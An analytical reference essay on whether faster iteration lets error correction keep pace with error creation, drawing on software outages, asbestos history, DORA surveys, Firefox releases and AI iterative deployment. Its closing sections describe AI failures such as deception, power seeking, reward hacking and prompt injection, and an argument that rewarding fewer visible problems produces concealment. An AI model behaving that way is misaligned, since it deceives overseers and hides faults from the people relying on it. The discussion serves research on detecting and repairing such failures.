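# Whether faster iteration speeds error correction as much as error creation

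## What it means for correction to keep pace with error

People who make complicated things seldom get them right the first time. They make a change, put it to use, observe the result and revise, and one such round is an iteration. Shorter iterations deliver improvements sooner, but also mistakes, because some changes turn out badly. People in software engineering, AI development and the study of how societies adopt new technologies disagree about whether faster iteration speeds up the correction of errors as much as their creation.

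Two cases lie near the ends of the range. On 5 December 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, a company whose servers stand between many websites and their visitors, switched off an internal testing tool, and websites began to fail. According to Cloudflare (2025), the change went live at 08:47, automated alerts went off at 08:50, engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic was back to normal by 09:12. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for about 28 per cent of the web traffic the company serves.

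The harm from asbestos took longer to appear. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, a history of the mineral and its regulation, reports that lung cancer appears 20 to 25 years after first exposure, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, after about 40 years on average. *Latency of Asbestos Disease among Insulation Workers* (Selikoff, Hammond and Seidman, 1980) followed 17,800 union members in the United States and Canada for ten years. Among men less than 15 years from their first job in the trade, 7 died of lung cancer, where general death rates predicted about 3. Among men 20 or more years from their first job, 450 died of it, where the rates predicted 94. A study that stopped at year 15 would have missed nearly all of the excess lung cancer deaths.

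### Errors, harms and delays

An error here is a change, or a feature of a system, that its makers or those affected would want undone if they knew its effects. It is distinct from the harm it causes. Cloudflare's error was a configuration change, and the harm was a stretch of failed web pages. With asbestos, the error was putting the fibre where people would breathe it, and the harm was disease. Decades can separate the two, and ending the error need not end the harm. Gee and Greenberg describe a London surgeon who died of mesothelioma at 47. As a student and trainee between 1966 and 1973, he had breathed dust from damaged pipe insulation in the tunnels under his hospital. Removing the insulation in 1974 would have protected later trainees but not him.

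An error's duration consists of detection lag and repair time. Detection lag runs from when the error takes effect to when someone able to act recognises it. Repair time runs from that recognition until the error's effects end. At Cloudflare, detection lag was three minutes and repair time was 22 minutes. The engineers repaired the error by rollback, which means returning a system to an earlier version after a faulty change. The errors open at a given moment are those that have taken effect but that nobody has yet repaired.

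Software engineers already measure time in much this way. *Anatomy of an Incident*, a report on how Google handles failures in its services, defines a time to detect and a time to repair. The time to repair ends when users are no longer affected, even if nobody has corrected the faulty code. Moving traffic to another region is enough, so the cause can remain after the repair. Cloudflare, for example, had a similar and longer outage on 18 November. It had planned safeguards against updates that spread everywhere at once, but had not finished building them when the December change went out.

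The length of the detection lag depends on when measurement starts. The December change failed because of a mistake in older code that, by Cloudflare's account, had gone undetected for many years. The mistake did nothing until engineers applied an emergency off-switch to a type of rule on which they had never used it. The lag was years if measured from the day a programmer wrote the line, but three minutes if measured from when the line first did damage. The definition above uses the second measure, which makes systems with many dormant faults look better. Even by that measure, the lag in software can be long. According to a handbook for reliability engineers from the technical publisher O'Reilly, serious incidents can go on for weeks or even years before anyone detects them.

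The delay between noticing a problem and correcting it is harder to shorten, because the person who sees the problem may have no power over it. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. A government inquiry in 1906 heard medical evidence about this but left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases. Britain's first dust regulations came in 1931, and Gee and Greenberg count two prosecutions under them up to 1968. The delay over asbestos came from both the slow development of the disease and the slow response of officials and employers, but only the response could have been faster.

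### Counting open errors

A theorem about queues connects the number of open errors with the time each one stays open. John Little, an operations researcher at MIT, published a proof of it in 1961, and it now carries his name. Little's law is that the average number of items in a system, L, equals the rate at which they arrive, λ, times the average time each one stays, W:

L = λW

If 100 customers an hour enter a shop and each stays half an hour, the shop holds 50 customers on average. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, gives a three-line proof of this relationship. Suppose N customers come and go between opening and closing, a period of length T, and the time they spend inside adds up to A. The average number inside is A/T, the arrival rate is N/T, and the average stay is A/N. Multiplying the arrival rate by the average stay cancels N and leaves A/T. This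 works because a customer in the shop adds one to the count while also adding minutes to their own stay. The result doesn't require a steady stream of arrivals or depend on the order in which customers leave.

An error opens when it takes effect and closes when someone repairs it, so the average number of open errors equals the rate at which errors take effect times the average time from effect to repair. *Anatomy of an Incident* uses a similar formula to calculate how long a service was unreliable, adding the time to detect and the time to repair, then multiplying the sum by the number of incidents.

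Little's law alone cannot predict what happens when people speed up. It relates three quantities in a record of past events, and Little is explicit that this is measurement, not forecasting. A forecast needs an assumption about how the stay changes with the pace. The assumption and numbers below are this reference's own, chosen to illustrate the mechanism, and no study measured them.

Let f faulty changes take effect per day at the original pace, and let a speed-up multiply that rate by s. Let each error stay open for a/s + c days. The part a shrinks with faster iteration. It consists of waiting for the next round: the next look at the monitoring data, say, or the next release that can carry a fix. The part c belongs to the calendar and stays the same however fast anyone works, as the latency of a cancer does. By Little's law,

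open errors = fs × (a/s + c) = f(a + sc)

Suppose there is one faulty change a day (f = 1) and ten days of shrinkable delay (a = 10), and the pace rises tenfold, from s = 1 to s = 10.

| Fixed delay c | Open errors at the old pace | Open errors at ten times the pace | Time each error stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 10 | 10 | falls from 10 days to 1 |
| 2 days | 12 | 30 | falls from 12 days to 3 |
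| 730 days | 740 | 7,310 | falls from 740 days to 731 |

With no fixed delay, ten times as many errors arrive but each stays open a tenth as long, so the number open at any time doesn't change. Correction then keeps pace in the full sense. With a fixed delay of two days, engineers close each error four times as fast as before, but two and a half times as many are open. With a fixed delay of two years, each error stays open almost as long as before, and the number open rises nearly tenfold.

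The size of c relative to a determines how soon this becomes a problem. The open count doubles when s reaches 2 + a/c, which is a sevenfold speed-up for c = 2 and barely more than a twofold one for c = 730. Ordinary software has a fixed delay as well. *Anatomy of an Incident* reports Google's finding that an outage lasts at least 20 to 30 minutes once a human has to step in. But 25 minutes is a very small part of ten days, so a team with that fixed delay could speed up more than 500-fold before its open errors doubled, if the rest of the delay shrank in proportion.

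The number of open errors eventually settles at 7,310. Suppose the speed-up happens on a single day. For the next two years, every error that surfaces dates from the slow period, so people still find and repair one a day while ten new ones take effect. The open count climbs by nine a day, but anyone watching only the discovered errors would notice no change until the two years are up. Asbestos in Britain followed roughly this pattern. Gee and Greenberg place the estimated peak of mesothelioma deaths 50 to 60 years after the peak of imports.

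Gee and Greenberg also describe a "latency lacuna", a problem that arises when people improve a product while evidence of its harm is still accumulating. By 1955 British factories had better dust control, but few workers had yet spent 20 to 25 years under it, so researchers could not say how dangerous the new conditions were. By the time they could, conditions had changed again. When c is long and the rounds are short, the evidence always concerns a version that people have already replaced.

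Two people can therefore disagree about whether correction kept pace in the middle row of the table, and both be right. One looks at how long each error stays open, which falls from 12 days to 3. The other looks at how many errors are open at a time, which rises from 12 to 30. If every open error does the same damage each day, the time open measures the damage from one faulty change, which a team wants to know before it ships the next one. The open count measures the total damage to everyone on a given day, and a regulator might reasonably care more about that. Little makes the same point about businesses, where some managers want high throughput, others short waits and others a small stock on hand. The law relates these three quantities, but managers still have to choose which to prioritize.

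Averages can hide the disagreement. Little shows that his law holds for each class of items separately and that the classes add up, so one can mix quick errors with slow ones. Suppose 99 of every 100 errors have no fixed delay and one has a fixed delay of two years, with f and a as before. At the original pace, about 17 errors are open. At ten times the pace, 83 are open, and 73 of those are slow, though only one in 100 new errors is slow. Meanwhile, the average time open falls by half, from about 17 days to about 8, and the typical error closes in a day. A team with that record would have good reason to think it was getting better at repair. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič used simulations of software incidents to reach a similar conclusion, that mean recovery times are a poor basis for decisions or for judging trends.

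### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula holds f fixed, which means assuming that the change failure rate, the share of software releases that cause a failure in use and need a fix or a rollback, is the same at every pace. It may well fall as the pace increases, because people who release more often usually release smaller changes. Harvey argues in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, a guide from a research programme on how software teams perform, that smaller changes are easier to reason about and recover from. If f falls far enough, the open count need not rise. With c = 2 and a tenfold speed-up, f would have to fall from 1 to 0.4 to hold the count at 12. With c = 730, it would have to fall to about 0.1, so that the faster process produced hardly more errors per day than the slow one. But f can also rise with pace if people check each change less carefully because there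 are more of them.

The term a/s also assumes, generously, that people can repair errors as fast as they arrive. If ten errors arrive each day instead of one, and people can repair only five, the backlog grows without limit, whatever the value of c. A long backlog may even slow the work of clearing it. Little describes a load test in which a server's response times rose gently at first and then sharply, until the server failed at about 18 requests a second. He thinks keeping track of the long queue used up capacity needed to serve it. After its second outage in three weeks, Cloudflare froze changes to its network until it had better ways to contain and reverse them.

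Errors also differ in severity, but a plain count gives a misplaced button the same weight as a carcinogen. In a more general version of the law, H = λG, each item has a weight for every moment it spends in the system, so one could measure damage per day instead of counting errors. The weights are usually missing, however, because nobody knows how much harm an undetected error is doing.

The long-run law does not apply to errors that nobody can undo, because it requires a finite average stay. These errors accumulate. If one faulty change in a thousand is irreparable, one faulty change a day adds a permanent error about every three years, and ten a day add one every hundred days. Faster detection helps only by preventing repeats of these errors. The model also leaves out benefits. Working ten times as fast may bring ten times as many good changes, and a community could sensibly accept 30 open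 errors instead of 12 in exchange.

The two main views disagree about which of these conditions hold in practice. The first, which Harvey summarizes as "speed and stability are not tradeoffs", is that small frequent changes, constant monitoring and rollback expose faults early, so people who change things quickly also repair them quickly. The second is that speed produces errors faster than anyone can find them, especially when the harm is spread thinly across a society and appears late. In terms of the formula, the first view implies that f falls as the pace rises and c stays close to zero, while the second implies that c is measured in years for the errors that matter most.

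## The case for speed in software delivery

In 2008 the online marketplace Etsy released new code twice a week. Each release took hours and needed at least three developers, with an operations engineer standing by, and the site tended to go down afterwards. By 2012 Etsy was releasing 25 times a day, and each release took between 70 and 150 seconds. In *Safe at Any Speed*, Price uses this history to argue that slow release processes cause the failures that managers introduced them to prevent. When releasing is painful, people save up their changes and release them together, and a large batch is harder to review, test and reverse. Price's other example is Monzo, a British bank that releases more than 100 times a day. Between mid-2018 and early 2020, its engineering staff grew from roughly 50 to more than 250, while releases per engineer increased and incidents declined.

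Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, made the same claim when it moved to six-week releases in 2011: "Small, frequent releases improve quality, too." The argument depends on four practices that work in sequence, each with calculable limits.

### From small changes to rollback

Suppose that one edit in 100 contains a harmful mistake, and that mistakes occur independently. A release with one edit then fails 1 per cent of the time, and a release with 100 edits fails 63 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Either way, 100 edits contain one faulty edit on average, so smaller releases don't by themselves reduce the number of mistakes, but they do make each mistake easier to find. When a one-edit release fails, engineers know which edit caused the failure, whereas finding one faulty edit among 100 takes about seven tests if they keep halving the batch. Some faults appear only when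 two edits interact, and 100 edits form 4,950 pairs.

Small changes may also contain fewer mistakes to begin with, because a reviewer can hold the whole change in mind. In *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?*, Castelluccio, An and Khomh (2017) found some evidence for this when they studied changes that Mozilla had rushed towards its users. The changes that caused new faults tended to be larger.

Staged release limits how many people encounter the faults that review and testing miss. A team might give the new version to 1 per cent of users and compare their crashes and response times with everyone else's. Monitoring has to separate new faults from the failures that happen anyway. *Predicting the Impact of Crashes Across Release Channels* (2024) describes how Firefox developers do this by grouping crash reports under signatures, labels that identify similar crashes, and linking each group to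 a bug report. An unfamiliar signature can reveal a new fault even when the total number of crashes hardly changes.

Once the alarm goes off, engineers can roll back without understanding the fault, because they know the previous version works. Rolling back a small release loses little good work. Rolling back a release of 100 edits also withdraws about 99 good ones, which tempts people to write a hasty fix instead. Whatever the size of the release, rollback restores the old code but not the data that the faulty code has deleted or corrupted.

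### How long a stage must last

The time that a staged release needs depends on how often the fault strikes. Let p be the share of sessions in which it causes a visible failure. The chance that n sessions all pass without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to a service with a million sessions a day, spread evenly over the day.

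| Share of sessions the fault hits | Sessions needed | Time at a 1 per cent stage | Time if everyone has the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 4 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 days | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 300 days | 3 days |

Staged release is therefore very good at catching severe faults and poor at catching rare ones. If the team releases daily, a fault that hits one session in 10,000 has only a 63 per cent chance of appearing even once before the next version replaces it. The team could expose 3 per cent of users instead of 1, which would supply the 30,000 sessions within a day but triple the number of people at risk. It could also watch each version for three days while starting a new one every day. Releases would stay daily, but every change, including repairs, would reach most users three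 days late.

The times in the table also depend on a single failure being enough to raise the alarm. Suppose instead that one session in 1,000 fails anyway and that the new failures look just like the old ones. The fault then raises the failure rate from 10 to 11 in 10,000 sessions. To detect that rise with 95 per cent probability, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the team needs about 1.1 million sessions, or nearly four months at a 1 per cent stage. If the new fault has its own crash signature, the background rate for that signature is zero and the wait drops back to three days.

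### A brake on releases

Even with these practices, a team could release so often that failures accumulate. Google's engineers addressed this with the error budget. A team sets a target for availability, such as 99.9 per cent, and treats the remaining 0.1 per cent as an allowance for failure. Over a 30-day month, that allows about 43 minutes of complete outage, or a longer partial failure. While some of the allowance remains, developers may release as often as they like. Once it is used up, they stop releasing new features and work on reliability until the service is back within its target. At Google, an outage that needs human intervention lasts at least 20 to 30 minutes, so two such outages in a month, if complete, would use up most or all of the allowance.

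An error budget limits how fast a team can release changes based on how much has recently gone wrong. This partly addresses the worry that fast teams create errors faster than they can fix them. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2021* (2021) found that teams using Google's reliability practices report higher operational performance, though this finding covers the practices as a group, not error budgets alone.

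However, the budget includes only the failures that monitoring counts, so a page that loads promptly but shows a wrong figure uses none of it. A fault that breaks one session in 10,000 could also stay live for all users for the whole month and use only a tenth of the budget for a 99.9 per cent target.

### What the DORA surveys found

The best-known evidence that fast teams are also safer comes from DORA, a research programme on software teams that Google bought in 2018. For its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, DORA asked almost 1,000 respondents how often their team released, how long a finished change took to reach users, how long the team took to restore service after an incident, and what share of its changes failed. DORA then used cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups similar answers, to sort the teams into four performance levels.

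| | Elite | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of teams, 2019 | 20% | 23% | 44% | 12% |
| Releases | several a day | daily to weekly | weekly to monthly | monthly to six-monthly |
| Time to restore service | under an hour | under a day | under a day | a week to a month |
| Change failure rate, 2019 | 0–15% | 0–15% | 0–15% | 46–60% |
| Change failure rate, 2024 | 5% | 20% | 10% | 40% |

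DORA reported that in 2019 elite teams released 208 times as often as low performers, had a change failure rate seven times lower, and recovered 2,604 times faster. It computed these ratios from representative values in each group's range. For releases, it compared four a day with seven a year. For recovery, it compared one hour with the average of a week and a month, but it entered the month as 5,040 hours, which is 30 weeks. With the 730-hour month it used elsewhere in the report, the recovery ratio is about 449.

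The gap in recovery time is still very large, and it matters more than the change failure rate. At DORA's representative values, an elite team releases so often that it has about 110 failed releases a year, while a low performer has about four. But the elite team's failures last an hour each, for a total of 110 hours, while the low performer's last about 449 hours each, for a total near 1,700. The elite team therefore has about 30 times as many failures but spends about a fifteenth as much time recovering from them. If the survey answers are accurate, this is the strongest support for the view that speed makes software safer.

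DORA measured recovery time from when a team detected an incident, though, so these figures leave out detection lag. If failures in both groups went unnoticed for an average of about 15 hours, that would be enough to erase the elite teams' advantage, because they would incur the delay 110 times a year and the low performers only four times. The case for speed thus depends on quick detection, which the survey did not measure.

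### How well the surveys hold up

Several features of the data weaken the headline ratios. The sevenfold gap in failure rates compares the fastest fifth of teams with the slowest eighth. All groups except the slowest share the same median bracket, and DORA found no significant difference between the average failure rates of the high and medium groups. The survey therefore offers little evidence that moving from monthly to daily releases reduces failures. Part of the slowest group's higher failure rate may also come from counting failures per release. As the example with 100 edits showed, people who make mistakes at the same rate have a much higher change failure rate if they release in large batches.

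DORA also formed the groups from the same four measures on which it then compared them. Cluster analysis looks for groups whose members resemble one another and differ from outsiders, so large gaps between the top and bottom groups are expected. The direction of the result is still informative, because if teams had to trade stability for speed, the method would have put fast teams with high failure rates in one group and slow, reliable teams in another, and in 2019 it did not. But the size of the ratios is weak evidence of how much a team would gain by speeding up.

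The answers are self-reported, and people who fill in surveys about software delivery probably care more about it than the average engineer. Price accepts this objection but replies that the correlation has appeared in ten consecutive years of data. That repetition rules out a chance result in one year, but it doesn't remove a bias that every year's survey shares.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. DORA reports that organisations with more than 5,000 employees perform worse, and suggests that heavy approval processes and tightly connected systems delay and destabilise their releases. If so, a company that released more often without loosening those connections might not become more stable.

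The change failure rate, the DORA measure that bears most directly on safety, has been hard to combine with the others from the start. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) reports that in the first study, in 2014, it did not correlate well enough with the other measures to form a single statistical factor with them, so DORA left it out of that year's definition of performance. DORA (2024) still describes it as an outlier. It correlates strongly with the other three measures, but statistical tests prevent researchers from combining all four. DORA therefore added a fifth measure, the rework rate, which is the share of releases that were unplanned and made only to fix a bug that users had encountered. The rework rate and the change failure rate formed a reliable factor, which DORA now calls stability. DORA moved recovery time, previously a measure of stability, to the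 measures of speed. The fast recovery of elite teams had been half of the earlier evidence that speed and stability go together. Under the new grouping, it is instead evidence that teams that are fast in one respect are also fast in another.

The 2024 survey also included a group that does not fit the pattern. The high group released more often than the medium group, but 20 per cent of its changes failed, against 10 per cent for the medium group. Taking the midpoints of the release brackets, the high group had about 13 times as many failures a year, and both groups typically recovered within a day. DORA ranked the faster group higher, but acknowledged that there may be no universal answer to whether more frequent releases or fewer failures are better. *DORA Report 2024* (2024), by RedMonk, an analyst firm that counts Google among its clients, points out a similar anomaly in 2016, when medium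 performers had a worse failure rate than low performers. RedMonk's *DORA 2025* (2025) reports that DORA abandoned the four levels in 2025, and that greater use of AI tools was still associated with less stable delivery.

### What happened when Firefox sped up

Firefox offers a more direct test, because Mozilla changed its release pace and its bug and crash records are public. Before 2011, major versions of Firefox could be more than a year apart. From version 5, Mozilla released one every six weeks. In *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues compared versions from before and after the switch. Users of the rapid releases did not report significantly more bugs after release, and developers fixed bugs faster. But when the browser crashed, it crashed earlier in a session.

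As *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (2013) notes, the study that found quicker fixes also found that developers fixed a smaller proportion of the reported bugs, and other research had found that fixing was slower under rapid releases. If developers fix only the easy bugs, the average time to a fix falls while the unfixed bugs accumulate. In the journal version of that paper, Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues analysed 312,502 runs of Firefox tests. After Firefox switched to rapid releases, testers covered a narrower range of functions and concentrated on those that seemed riskiest. That is a sensible use of limited time, but it leaves faults in the neglected functions for users to find.

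In *The Impact of Switching to a Rapid Release Cycle*, da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) examined 72,114 Firefox issue reports and found that a completed fix waited a median of 50 days longer to reach users in a release under the rapid cycle. They found that the traditional releases had prioritised the backlog of older issues, whereas the rapid ones favoured issues that developers had resolved during the current cycle.

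The design of Mozilla's release process probably added to the wait. Castelluccio and colleagues describe a pipeline in which a change spent up to six weeks in a development version, Nightly, then six weeks in each of two test versions, Aurora and Beta. Mozilla released a new Firefox every six weeks, but an ordinary change took 12 to 18 weeks to reach a release. Mozilla had shortened the time between releases without shortening the time each change spent in the pipeline, and the same is true of the team that releases daily but watches each version for three days.

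For urgent repairs, Mozilla let developers skip part of the pipeline, a practice it calls uplift. Castelluccio and colleagues counted 7,267 uplift requests across 33,664 issue reports between September 2014 and August 2016. Each skipped version removed six weeks of testing, and some of the hurried repairs introduced new faults. To limit this risk, release managers, who had not reviewed the change themselves, decided on each request and applied stricter rules the closer a change would come to ordinary users. The process has since become shorter, and *Decoding the Issue Resolution Process in Practice via Issue Report Analysis* (2025) describes a single test stage of four weeks.

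### Other records of fast releases

Firefox is only one product. In *Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?*, Jansen, Abou Khalil and colleagues (2021) compared 420 open-source projects, most of whose releases came less than five weeks apart. Projects with shorter cycles did not differ significantly in how long they took to fix bugs, what share they fixed, or how many bugs survived from one release to the next. Fixing time was measured from when a bug report was opened to when it was closed, so it mostly reflects diagnosis and repair, which apparently take about as long whatever the release schedule. This would limit how much a team can shorten an error's life by releasing more often, although a comparison between projects cannot show what would happen if one of them changed its pace.

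Users seem to welcome quick repairs more than other quick changes. In *Towards Release Strategy Optimization for Apps in Google Play*, Shen, Lu and Hu (2018) followed 17,820 apps for 105 days and recorded 41,028 updates. When an app's ratings were falling, a prompt update was more likely to reverse the decline than a late one. They advise developers to release urgent bug fixes without hesitation but to be cautious about changing features too often. However, ratings only capture faults that users notice and dislike.

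*Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (2016), by Savor and colleagues, is the most favourable account from inside large companies. It reports that an engineering team could grow 20-fold and its code 50-fold, with many small releases a day, without harming productivity or quality. Some of the researchers worked for Facebook or OANDA, a currency-trading firm. Their result is good evidence that teams can release often at a large scale and keep quality steady, but weaker evidence that releasing often improves quality.

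### An update that outran rollback

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. The company withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the update disabled about 8.5 million machines in that time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems.

The update contained data for recognising attacks, which CrowdStrike's software reads from inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. It made the software look for a 21st value in a list of 20, and such an error in the kernel stops the whole computer. When people restarted their machines, the software loaded the same file and crashed them again, often before they could download the corrected version. Technicians had to start these machines in a recovery mode and delete the file, often by hand. If the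 disk was encrypted, they first had to find a recovery key. CrowdStrike reported on 25 July, six days later, that more than 97 per cent of the affected type of installation was running again.

By the rule of three, a fault that crashes nearly every machine it reaches can be found by testing on only a handful of machines. Sending the faulty CrowdStrike update to a small first group would have exposed the problem within minutes. Customers could delay new versions of the CrowdStrike program itself, but the company sent updates of this kind to everyone at once, because they carried information about current attacks and a delay would have left machines unprotected. It later promised to stage these updates too. Advocates of frequent releases can fairly reply that CrowdStrike had left out one of the practices their case depends on. Even so, CrowdStrike withdrew the update in little more than an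 hour, but repairing the machines took days, because rollback only works on a computer that can still receive the earlier version.

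## The case for learning from AI systems by testing and releasing them

CrowdStrike's engineers could recognise their failure at once because the computers stopped, but developers of AI systems often don't know clearly beforehand what failure will look like. They train a model (the large network of numbers behind a product such as ChatGPT) on examples instead of specifying its behaviour line by line. They therefore learn much of what it can do, and what it does badly, by trying it out.

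People draw two claims from this and often treat them as one. Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing successive AI systems to the public partly to learn about their risks, and its advocates claim that release reveals risks no forecast would. Empirical alignment is the view that alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, advances mainly through experiments on real models. A company could run such experiments without releasing anything, or release products often and learn a great deal about how people misuse them without making progress on alignment.

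### Releasing in steps

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early March 2025, bases the case for iterative deployment on how AI progresses. The company once expected artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a single jump. In that case, developers would learn little about the strong system from weaker ones, and they should treat each system with more caution than its abilities seem to require. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early text generator it initially withheld for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and holds that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

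Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued in April 2023 that the steps should also be small (quoted in Willison, 2023). He wanted AI to have "early and frequent contact with reality" and suggested releasing successive checkpoints, versions of a model saved during one training run, instead of occasional major upgrades. As in the software engineers' case for small batches, developers could trace a fault to the checkpoint where it first appeared. But each checkpoint differs from the previous one by a vast number of small adjustments, so finding the right checkpoint doesn't tell developers what in the training caused the fault. Going back to the earlier version is easier than fixing the later one.

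OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal release of a model built to work unattended for long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, changed the training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

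Here OpenAI found and fixed a problem, and finding it depended on people using the model. But this supports only a staged release that starts inside the company, not a public one. The users were OpenAI employees, and the company was monitoring the model and could cut off access. OpenAI also judged its own repair, and it rated the misbehaviour that its new safeguards still missed as minor.

OpenAI accepts that learning from releases has limits. It says some future models may be too risky to release even if their benefits are large, in which case it might restrict them to trusted users or release only their outputs. A developer can also roll back a model only while it still controls the system. Once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that define the model, anyone can keep a copy.

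Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected to the statement as soon as it appeared. According to Fortune (2025), he thinks it tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The doctrine's premise gives his objection some support, because if use reveals risks that nobody forecast, finding no danger before release is weak evidence that a model is safe.

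The same method can apply to the rules for managing AI risks. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Karnofsky (2024) contrasts AI with nuclear power, where operators can put numbers on a limited set of known risks. He thinks AI companies could need decades of research to reach that stage. He would rather they publish rough if-then commitments now and keep revising them. These are promises to adopt certain safeguards if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced its version, it warned that "rapid iteration and course correction will almost certainly be necessary".

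Karnofsky found in December 2024 that the companies had published few revisions. Not every revision is a correction, either. Anthropic had loosened parts of its policy after trying to apply it, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a company relaxes a rule because it was mistaken or because it was inconvenient. Governments would revise their rules even more slowly, since each change to a law reopens a political fight. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and through her has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

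### Testing repairs on real models

Researchers can do empirical alignment work without releasing a model to the public. They can provoke a failure in a model, change how they train it, and measure whether the failure becomes rarer. OpenAI favours this empirical approach over working from theory alone, though it calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

The best evidence that people can speed up this kind of correction comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They used Claude Opus 4.8 to run automated researchers, programs that read the literature, propose a training method, write the code, try it on a small open model and use the score to decide what to try next. Five of these programs worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method got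 about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and the programs could not copy answers from a stronger model. All ten failures had already been widely studied.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing |
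| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an unneeded advantage |
| Deception | States under pressure what conflicts with its own knowledge |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
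| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently where it does not know |

For each failure, the automated researchers tried to improve on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each one:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. They then took the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 average 0.33 but have a geometric mean of 0, so a method could not win by doing well on two tests and making no progress on the third. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

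For all ten failures, the leading method beat the original model on a benchmark that the automated researchers never saw. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and, in almost every case, reduced the bad behaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. When the automated researchers worked towards only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise. The improvements were partial. In two runs on sycophancy with the full system, the best methods closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

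For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they supplied 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the best automated method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, and the programs took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. On three of the seven, however, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. On the other four, the programs took 8.6 hours to get ahead.

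Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people submitted an idea once and never saw how it scored, while the programs could learn from every attempt. The automated result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods each received a score with some random error, the highest score would typically be about two and a half standard deviations above their true value. Testing on an unseen benchmark guards against this when judging whether the methods work at all, but it doesn't make the comparison with the humans fair. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might have produced stronger ideas.

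A fairer comparison is between ways of working. Someone who can test 150 ideas in two days may not need any of them to be brilliant. At the paper's rate of about $4 an hour for each program, running five programs for 48 hours costs $960 in model fees, excluding graphics processors. A researcher paid $150 an hour costs $1,200 for eight hours. The programs did no better when Chen and colleagues started them from a human idea.

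In an early trial on a much stronger system, they had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. They had chosen that version for its score on the same kind of audit, so the result may partly reflect luck. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, whose models the study used.

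Like DORA's recovery figures, these results cover the time taken to repair a failure but not the time taken to detect it. A failure could enter the study only after people had noticed it, defined it and built tests for it. Chen and colleagues write that without benchmarks, automated researchers have nothing to work towards. They also worry about failures that appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days. If each test takes a week, researchers can't test hundreds of repairs in a weekend, so alignment may improve more slowly than abilities that are quicker to measure.

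### When fewer visible errors are not fewer errors

Alignment researcher John Wentworth bases the main objection on that gap between errors and noticed errors. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, he agrees with his opponents that in most technical fields people try a design, see what goes wrong and revise it until it works. But he argues that people can respond only to problems they see, so if they reward a system for showing fewer problems, they will get some real repairs and some concealment. Nobody works on the concealed problems, so these make up a growing share of what remains as the visible ones disappear, and a serious failure can arrive without warning.

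He illustrates this with a software executive who, worried about errors, pays developers a bonus when a change reduces the error messages on his dashboard and docks their pay when it increases them. The developers soon discover that deleting a message is easier than fixing the fault. The software now fails silently, so the dashboard improves but the customers are no better off.

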